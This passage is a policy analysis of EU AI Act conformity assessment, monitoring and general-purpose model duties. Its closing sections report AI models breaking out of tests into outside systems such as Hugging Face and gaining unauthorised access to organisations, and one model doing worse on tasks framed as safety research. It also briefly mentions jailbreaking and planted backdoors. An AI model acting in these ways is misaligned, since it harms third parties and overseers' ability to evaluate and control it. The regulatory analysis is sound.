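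The Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation that may settle some of these issues. It would replace the current regulation of 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusivity and deals with access to standards. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it may come too late for most of the draft AI standards.

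### Common specifications as a fallback

If standards arrive late or neglect fundamental rights, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These create the same presumption of conformity but are somewhat harder to ignore than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance can explain what the Commission expects, but it creates no presumption of conformity, so the provider of a screening tool would still have to prove from scratch that the tool's accuracy is appropriate.

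The Ada Lovelace Institute favours common specifications for concerns about safety and fundamental rights that the technical standards do not capture. These specifications would have clear advantages for a question such as how many suitable applicants a tool should be allowed to miss, because the Commission answers to the European Parliament and anyone could read the text for free in the Official Journal. But the Commission has far fewer engineers than the industry it regulates, and a specification that officials write quickly might prescribe tests that do not work.

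To limit that risk, JTC 21 could describe how to measure a miss rate and its uncertainty, and the Commission could set the highest acceptable rate for a particular use after public consultation. The Commission would need to start soon, since recruitment tools must comply from December 2027 even if neither the method nor the limit has been published.

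## Conformity assessment: who checks a system and what they can verify

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must decide whether it meets Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, even if the standards are unfinished. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns this decision to the provider for some systems and to a notified body for others.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
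| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment and education | The provider |
| Biometrics: remote identification, categorisation of people, emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions | As above, but a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body |
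| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

Providers of biometric systems have no real choice for now, because the only standard cited so far covers quality management and none covers accuracy or robustness. If that is still the case in December 2027, every new biometric system will need assessment by a notified body. Some product laws also let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

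In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council made it easier for existing notified bodies to take on this work. A body that already assesses medical devices or lifts may assess the AI in them if an authority has checked the body's independence and expertise. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this temporary power as lasting 18 months, but the article only sets a deadline for the application, so it is unclear whether a body still waiting for designation could assess AI in August 2028, when the high-risk rules for products begin.

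A body's designation covers only some of the kinds of AI that the amended Act lists under 22 codes. To assess the tuberculosis detector, a body would need the codes for medical devices and for systems that process images. It would need another code for generative AI.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise the use of product laws to decide which AI is high-risk. All four work at Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of conformity assessors. They argue that this classification neglects risks specific to AI. If a product law lets a manufacturer assess its product without a third party, AI added to that product is not high-risk on this route, however unpredictable it is.

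### Internal control by the provider

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, a provider that assesses its own system takes three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

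None of these steps requires a new test. The provider must have tested the system earlier, under Article 9, and now reviews its own results. At the company with the CV-screening tool, the same manager could set the acceptable miss rate, choose the test data and approve the outcome, because Annex VI does not require a separate reviewer.

The provider can normally see everything it needs, unless it has built the tool on another firm's model. Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Without that access, the provider could still measure how often the finished tool makes errors, but it might not be able to check the model's training data for bias.

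The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment and the other Annex III uses without a new law. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What a notified body may see and test

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body much more to do. It assesses the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation and issues a certificate if the system conforms. Its access widens in stages:

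- Documents: it receives the full technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies, including somewhat larger "mid-caps", may use a simplified form, which the body must accept.
- Data: where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for its task.
- Tests: it may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
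- Model: it may examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.
- Premises: it may enter the places where the provider designs and tests the system, and it must carry out periodic audits.

An assessor can measure a system's error rate without access to its parameters, by running it on suitable cases. The restriction on model access therefore matters mainly when the assessor is looking for faults that ordinary inputs do not reveal, such as hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training.

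Suitable test cases are hard for a notified body to find. If a provider collected all its X-rays at one hospital, repeating the test on the same X-rays won't show whether the system works on X-rays from other hospitals. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, therefore expects its members to need independent, well-documented data sets for some tests, according to its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Annex VII entitles notified bodies to access the provider's data, but not data held by others.

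The provider also chooses the notified body and pays it. To prevent providers from trying several notified bodies at once, Annex VII requires them to declare in writing that they have not lodged the same application with another. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment of some systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

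### The PIP breast implants

Notified bodies have assessed medical devices since the 1990s. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE marking after the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system and design documents. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2006 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect PIP's business records or the implants themselves. In 2010 French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

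Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation from one.

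The certificate therefore meant that TÜV Rheinland had examined the design and the quality system PIP presented, but it did not guarantee that the implants on sale matched that design.

The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. This rule protects patients whose devices contain AI, but Annex VII of the AI Act, which governs biometric systems, mentions only "periodic" audits. Annex VII is stricter than the old medical devices directive in one respect, because a notified body that is dissatisfied with the provider's tests must run its own. *Schmitt* interpreted that directive, which has since been repealed, so a court would have to decide how far the ruling applies to AI.

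An assessor can detect a substitution more easily in software than in implants. It can calculate a digital fingerprint of the program it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of a copy on sale. If the two differ, someone has changed the program. This method is of little use if the provider retrains the system every month, because the fingerprint changes each time, or if the system runs only on the provider's servers, where customers cannot inspect the program.

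### Fifty-three controls and thirteen tests

Annex VII gives an assessor powers but no list of checks. Buscemi and colleagues propose one, breaking their eleven requirements into 48 parts and attaching 66 checks to them. Of these checks, 53 are controls on processes and safeguards, and 13 are tests of the system's behaviour. The requirements on human oversight, accountability, quality management and record-keeping have no tests.

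Technical robustness and safety has five checks, more than any other requirement. The table lists them with the entries from a trial application at Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer. Scania's system monitors a vehicle's internal network and flags messages that may be part of a cyberattack.

| Check | Type | Entry for the Scania system |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing under extreme loads or unusual cases | Test | Engineers ran early models on heavy simulated traffic |
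| Detection of changes in the data | Test | Watch for changes in network traffic, for example after software updates, and then review or retrain the model |
| Deliberate fault injection | Test | None |
| Backup components | Control | Switch to simpler rules or human monitoring if the model fails |
| Red teaming | Test | Testers used artificial attacks, including manipulated clock signals |
| Handover to a human | Control | A person must verify detections with low confidence |
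| Calibration of confidence scores | Test | Performance figures include confidence intervals, and engineers can adjust the thresholds |

Buscemi and colleagues applied ten of the eleven requirements in this way, leaving out societal and environmental well-being. This gives engineers, lawyers and auditors a common list that makes gaps, such as the missing fault injection, easy to see. It also produces a file that assessors in different countries could compare.

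The entries are weaker evidence that the system works. Some describe finished work, while others are instructions for later work. The case study reports no detection rate, although it requires the engineers to provide one. Several tests are worded as questions about procedure, such as whether anyone has exposed the system to extreme loads, and none has a pass mark. A system that failed its stress test could still satisfy an assessor who asked only whether the test took place.

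The confidence intervals in the calibration entry do not satisfy the calibration check, because they do not show whether the system's confidence scores match how often it is right. According to the bias entry under fairness, the engineers balanced the types of attack in the data. This is sensible for a system that judges network traffic, but it has little to do with discrimination against people.

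The trial was also not a legal assessment. According to Jacobs and colleagues, vehicles fall under separate legislation, so no conformity assessment procedure for the AI Act's requirements currently applies to them.

### A shared language for functions and norms

Mismatches like the one over calibration arise partly because lawyers and developers describe a system differently. Di Scala and colleagues propose a shared language that would start from what each component does, such as extracting data, ranking items or classifying images. It would record the component's inputs, outputs and dependence on other components, then link the component to a legal or ethical requirement with a relation such as "supports", "negatively affects" or "possibly affects".

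In the CV-screening tool, the component that extracts facts from a CV would "possibly affect" non-discrimination, because it may misread unusual layouts. The ranking component depends on the extraction component, so an assessor would know to test the two together. Di Scala and colleagues cite research in which developers struggled to turn data protection rules into software, and expect the same difficulty with the AI Act.

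Di Scala and colleagues want the language to inform an assessment and guide development, starting with a few types of system and a few requirements. Their warning against using it as a stamp of approval is justified, because a link records only what a type of component tends to do, and nobody has measured whether the particular component being assessed does it.

### Documents, measures and use

An assessor who wants to know whether a system deserves its CE marking has three things to find out:

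- whether the provider produced the required documents and followed the required procedures
- whether the provider's measure captures what the law protects
- whether the result will hold when people use the system

Ferrario describes triage software that its provider tested extensively and had certified before sale. If the documentation were complete, with a risk analysis, test results, logs and a monitoring plan, an assessor could tick every relevant control on the list by Buscemi and colleagues, but the software could still fail in use.

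In the earlier illustration, the provider's 5% limit on missed urgent patients is reasonable, since it addresses the most dangerous kind of error, but it is incomplete because it treats all urgent patients as one group.

The result then fails in some hospitals and holds in others. With the earlier miss rates of 3% for familiar urgent cases and 10% for the new disease, and with s as the share of urgent patients who have the disease, the overall miss rate is

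0.03 × (1 − s) + 0.10 × s = 0.03 + 0.07 × s

The miss rate exceeds the provider's limit of 5% once more than about 29% of urgent patients have the disease. Twelve institutions in the same country use the software. The miss rate is 4.4% where a fifth of urgent patients have the disease and 5.8% where two-fifths do, even though the documents are identical in both places.

Although an assessor could not have tested the software on a disease that did not yet exist, they could have given it records unlike any in its training data and checked whether it warned staff or ranked those patients with full confidence. Trials in real hospitals before sale can also bring test conditions closer to those of actual use. The July 2026 amendment extended the Act's rules on such trials to AI in medical devices and other products under Annex I.

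A system can also be accurate but fail the legal requirements. A provider whose CV-screening tool misses only 2% of suitable applicants cannot lawfully sell it if the provider kept no records of how it built or tested the tool. This rule still protects applicants, because without records nobody could check the 2% figure or find out what went wrong if it rose.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

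A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when assessed. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose.

Recital 128 goes further than Article 3 because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. A provider that moves its CV-screening tool to a new operating system and gets the same test results could rely on the narrower wording of Article 3.

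Systems that continue to learn may change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The provider of the triage software could write that it will retrain the model every month and release a new version only if it misses at most 5% of urgent patients, both overall and in each age group. An assessor can evaluate that plan before the software is sold. A plan to "update the model as needed" would not qualify, because it doesn't specify any changes in advance.

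If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a new assessment is needed, and also pays for it. Ferrario warns that vague rules encourage companies to exploit the ambiguity.

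Ferrario uses the case of a hospital triage model to ask when a retrained system is still the one that was assessed. The provider retrained the model during an outbreak and added fairness constraints and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's ranking. Hospital engineers made further changes without the provider's supervision. Accuracy stayed stable, and the provider insisted the system was still the same. Many clinicians disagreed, partly because the explanations had become useless for talking to patients' families.

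Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its documented commitments and its level of trustworthiness. The new constraints and explanations changed the commitments, so the system became a new one unless the provider had planned for these changes. The Act could lead to the same result, because useless explanations may affect compliance with Articles 13 and 14 even when accuracy is stable. If the engineers' changes were substantial, the hospital may also have become a provider.

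Requiring exact equality would be too strict, since almost every update changes some figure slightly. Ferrario therefore proposes a few broad levels of trustworthiness, with a possible reassessment when a system moves from one to another. Under a literal reading, a system would also count as new if an update raised it to a higher level. A regulator that adopted the idea would have to exempt improvements to avoid penalising providers for making them.

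The same problem arises with copies of the software. If it harms a patient in one hospital, an authority has to decide whether the other eleven are using the same system and must act too. For stand-alone systems, Ferrario finds no test for this in the Act. In July 2026, legislators referred to systems of the same "type and model" when explaining the exemption for products already on sale, but did not define the phrase.

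### Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and to evaluate whether the system still complies. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. In July 2026, legislators replaced this requirement with one for guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment tools begin.

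Monitoring can supply results from actual use, which no assessment before sale can. How much it reveals depends on whether anyone looks for the errors. When a hospital system misses an urgent patient, staff often notice because the patient gets worse, but when a screening tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the error stays hidden unless somebody rereads the rejected applications.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1,000 of them are suitable, and the tool rejects 8,000 applicants. If it misses 5% of the suitable applicants, 50 of those rejected are suitable. A recruiter who rereads 400 randomly chosen rejections will find two or three suitable applicants on average. If the tool misses 15%, the recruiter will find seven or eight. With such small numbers, one employer could easily mistake a bad tool for a good one. If twenty similar employers each reread 400 rejections and sent the results to the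 provider, the expected totals would be 50 and 150, which are hard to confuse. Only the provider can combine these results, so its monitoring plan should specify how employers will collect them.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. From these reports, an authority can learn of a fault that no test covered and decide to check other users of the same system.

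Incident reports are poor evidence of how often a system fails. Five reports could come from a thousand uses or a million, and a provider that investigates complaints carefully may report more incidents than one that ignores them. Discrimination by a screening tool may produce no reports at all.

National bodies that protect fundamental rights can look for such cases themselves. Under Article 77, as amended in July 2026, an equality body that needs a screening tool's documentation for its work can request it from the market surveillance authority. The authority must obtain the documentation from the provider or the employer if necessary. The equality body could then compare the provider's error rates for different groups with the complaints it has received from applicants.

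## General-purpose models and agents, which have no single intended purpose

A company that sells a CV-screening tool may build it on another firm's language model, which translators, programmers and teachers also use. The Act judges the tool against its intended purpose. The definition of that term, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, includes "the specific context and conditions of use", which the underlying model lacks. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, but it doesn't specify what success rate counts as competent.

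The Act also ties "performance" to the intended purpose, so a general-purpose model has no performance in the Act's sense until someone builds it into a system for a particular use.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they give a model a single accuracy figure. Suppose a model gets 98% of summaries, 90% of programming tasks and 70% of CV rankings right. A test with equal numbers of each gives 86%. A test with 80% summaries, 10% programming tasks and 10% CV rankings gives 94.4%. Both figures are correct, but the screening company can't learn from either that its tool will get three rankings in ten wrong.

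### What Articles 53 and 55 require instead

The AI Act sets separate duties for the developers of these models. *Article 53* (European Commission) applies to all of them, with an exception for some open-source models. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds duties for models with "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely through the systems built on them and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

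The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended text. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, exceeding the threshold. The threshold measures the scale of training, so it doesn't show whether a model is reliable.

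| Duty | Models covered | Connection with accuracy or robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results, for authorities on request | All except open-source models without systemic risk | Records results but sets no minimum |
| Information for companies that build on the model | As above | Must explain capabilities and limitations |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | All | None |
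| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Systemic risk | Looks for systemic risks, not everyday errors |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Systemic risk | Covers unreliable behaviour if it could cause harm on a large scale |
| Reports of serious incidents | Systemic risk | Provides evidence of failures |
| Cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure | Systemic risk | Protects against theft and tampering |

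Neither article explicitly requires the model to be accurate or robust. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, measures a kind of robustness, but only to find and reduce systemic risks. A developer could therefore comply with both articles even if its model gave a CV a different score whenever someone reworded it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that explains how developers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, a developer writes down its method for managing risk and evaluates the model before release against the levels of systemic risk it will accept. The developer sets these levels itself, just as companies choose their own risk limits under Article 9.

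The Code does require one kind of robustness: a developer's safety measures must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, such as "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. This requirement protects the public from misuse of the model but does not protect a job applicant from a wrong score.

Most of the developers concerned have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. They may use it to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists, but only a standard would give them a presumption of conformity. Developers that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

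### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

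Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* shows that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Before requiring measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting any of these measures, and describes this as its preferred first step.

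The Commission can already act against a developer that withholds documentation, but no authority can enforce Article 15 against a recruitment tool before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer. A company that makes a recruitment tool could use this channel now, before its own duties begin, if it cannot get the information it needs from the model's developer.

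Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### COMPL-AI: from principles to benchmarks

Before the Code existed, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to make the Act's requirements measurable for language models. The team came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. It worked in four steps:

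1. It collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and models with systemic risk, and arranged them under the six ethical principles that Recital 27 explains.
2. It translated them into technical requirements and marked which category of model or system each one applied to.
3. It searched the research literature for benchmarks, or standard tests, that matched these requirements and put them into one open-source program.
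4. It ran the program on 12 prominent language models.

Smaller models generally scored poorly on technical robustness and safety, and almost all models had shortcomings in diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Guldimann and colleagues suggested that developers had prioritized capabilities over other concerns. They agreed with an earlier study that no current model fully complied with the Act.

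That conclusion is stricter than the law. Guldimann and colleagues tested every model against the combined requirements of all three categories, so a model could lose points on a duty that binds only providers of high-risk systems. Readers can use the marks in the second step to separate these duties. Guldimann and colleagues also warn that their results have no legal force.

Researchers could not test every requirement. The Act's principles call for "appropriate" explainability, but the researchers had no suitable tool for measuring it, and "appropriate" does not specify how much is needed. They did test privacy, but found that the privacy benchmarks were often too simple and fragile to support a conclusion. Tests of capabilities were much more thorough.

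COMPL-AI's larger limitation is that a benchmark cannot supply the specific purpose that a general-purpose model lacks. A fairness score based on general questions does not show whether a model used to screen job applicants will mark down parents with career breaks. Much more capable models have also replaced the 2024 models that COMPL-AI scored.

Guldimann and colleagues hoped their work would help the drafters of the Code of Practice. The finished Code is now the main official guide for developers, but it prescribes no fixed set of benchmarks. Developers choose evaluations that suit the systemic risk and reflect the state of the art, so the tests can change as models improve, but different developers' results are harder to compare. Article 53 allows the Commission to set common measurement methods for developers' documentation, particularly for training computation and energy use, neither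 of which measures how often a model is right.

For high-risk systems, later researchers have mostly moved from scoring models to examining particular systems. Examples include the checks by Buscemi and colleagues that Scania tried out and a set of questions for recruitment software.

### Who can answer the Article 15 questions for a recruitment tool?

Punzi and colleagues wrote those questions for what they consider the hardest case, in which a company builds its tool on another firm's language model without training the model further. The model's developer is the "upstream" provider, and the company that builds the tool is the "downstream" provider. The downstream provider is responsible for the finished tool's compliance with the high-risk rules, even though it did not make the model, which is the tool's most important part. A firm that both develops the model and sells the tool has both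 sets of duties.

Some questions under Article 15 require only access to the finished tool, while others depend on facts that the developer alone knows.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How many suitable applicants does the tool miss, overall and in each group? | The company, by testing the tool |
| Does a CV get the same score on a second run, or after rewording? | The company, by testing the tool |
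| Can hidden text raise a score? | The company, for the tricks it thinks of |
| Did the model's training data include the test CVs? | The developer |
| Could an attacker have tampered with the training data? | The developer |
| When will the model change, and how? | The developer, although the company can test the tool again afterwards |

The company's own test results can depend on whether the model was trained on the test data, which the company does not know. Suppose it tests the tool on the CVs of 1,000 suitable applicants from a public collection, and the tool misses 46 (4.6%), within the company's limit of 5%. Unknown to the company, the developer had trained the model on 400 of these CVs, with the correct answers. The tool missed only 4 of those 400 but 42 of the other 600, so its miss rate for new applicants is about 7%. The company could avoid this problem by testing on CVs that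 have never been public, but it would have to collect them and pay experts to judge them.

Article 53 gives the company a right to some of the missing information. The developer's documentation must enable companies that build on the model to understand its capabilities and limitations and to "comply with their obligations". However, developers may protect trade secrets, and the minimum list in Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, input formats and the origin of its training data, but no error rates. Even a developer that disclosed everything could not supply the tool's miss rate, because it also depends on the company's instructions to the model and the jobs its customers advertise.

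The company can reduce its dependence by choosing a different design. Punzi and colleagues describe older tools that score a CV by counting the words it shares with a job description, giving some words more weight. An auditor can trace such a score, but the tool may treat "led a team" and "managed staff" as unrelated. A language model can match phrases with similar meanings, but its scores are hard to trace. If the company downloads a language model's parameters, it controls when the model changes, but it still cannot read the reasons for a score from billions of numbers.

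### Agents and the unit of accuracy

A language model that scores CVs produces one answer for each applicant, whereas an agent might search for candidates, write to them, read their replies and book interviews. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), by the legal and policy researchers Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues that the Act rests on the assumptions that AI systems have clear boundaries when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided clearly between companies. All of these assumptions are weaker for agents, because agents plan, use other software and adapt over long series of actions.

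Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but an agent is high-risk only if it falls under one of the two routes. Suppose a provider advertises its agent for "any office task", and a manager asks it to find the ten best applicants for a post. Arguably, the advertisement made recruitment part of the agent's intended purpose, so the provider had to meet Articles 8 to 15. If the provider's instructions ruled out recruitment, the manager's employer might become the provider instead, because it gave the agent a high-risk purpose, and would then have to test the agent.

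Gardhouse and colleagues consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poor measures of an agent's performance, although robustness comes closest to the concern. Accuracy is a poor measure partly because it can be counted per step or per task. Suppose a recruitment agent takes 20 steps for each applicant and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it handles only 82% of applicants without a mistake (0.99²⁰). The provider could declare either figure, since Article 15 does not specify whether accuracy refers to steps or completed tasks. Consistency has a similar problem, because two runs may take different routes to an equally good result.

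Despite these objections, accuracy can still be useful for an agent that its provider limits to one job, such as recruitment. The provider can count how many suitable applicants reach an interview, however the agent gets them there. It would have to combine that measure with others, such as how often the agent sends private information to the wrong person. The provider of an agent sold for any task has no comparable outcome to count.

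Agents are also harder to oversee. A recruiter can reread a rejected CV, but may learn of an agent's email only after the candidate has received it. The power to override an output under Article 14 is of little use once the action has taken effect, so the provider would have to make the agent request approval before taking irreversible steps.

### Do test results carry over to use?

An agent that does well in one place can do badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better there. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the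 headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it dealt with different people and requests and gave away a games console. Two offices are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results show why an agent's success at its developer's office is weak evidence that it will succeed at a customer's.

The wording of a task can also affect the result. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on matched tasks when they were framed as safety research. A test result may therefore hold only for the framing the testers used. This finding does not show that models treat job applications differently during an audit, but a screening company could check by giving its tool the same CVs under several descriptions, such as a routine application, a benchmark and a discrimination audit. If the miss rate were 4% in the audit and 8% in the routine run, the company could not rely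 on the audit result to predict the miss rate in ordinary use.

Tests can themselves cause harm. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and a model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The barrier between a test and the outside world can also fail, so a developer that relies on it needs evidence of how reliable it is.

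### The Commission's response to the incidents

In August 2026 the Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

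OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson had said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

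### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission may lack the power to impose penalties for the incidents. The AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer puts it on the market or into service (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. Other EU law still applies to exempt activities.

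The same paragraph excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. The Commission would have difficulty arguing that an escape counts as such testing, because the Act defines it as testing a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory to gather data and check conformity. A developer whose model escapes by accident is not running such a test, and the model may have no intended purpose. A court could still extend the exclusion to escapes to serve the Act's protective aims, but it would have to read the definition more broadly than its wording supports.

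The Commission has a better argument if the developer had already put the model to use. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases, and notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) earlier set out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover internal use.

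The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this view. It treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission could rely on this interpretation if OpenAI's staff were using the research model for their daily work, but the exemption would probably apply if they were only testing it.

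For models already on sale, the Commission can also use Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument gives practical effect to the words "the development", but a developer could reply that the exemption would mean little if Article 55 brought the same tests back under the Act.

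Lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend the Act to cover models that are still being tested. An amendment could settle the question for later tests, but the Commission would still have to judge the 2026 incidents under the current text.
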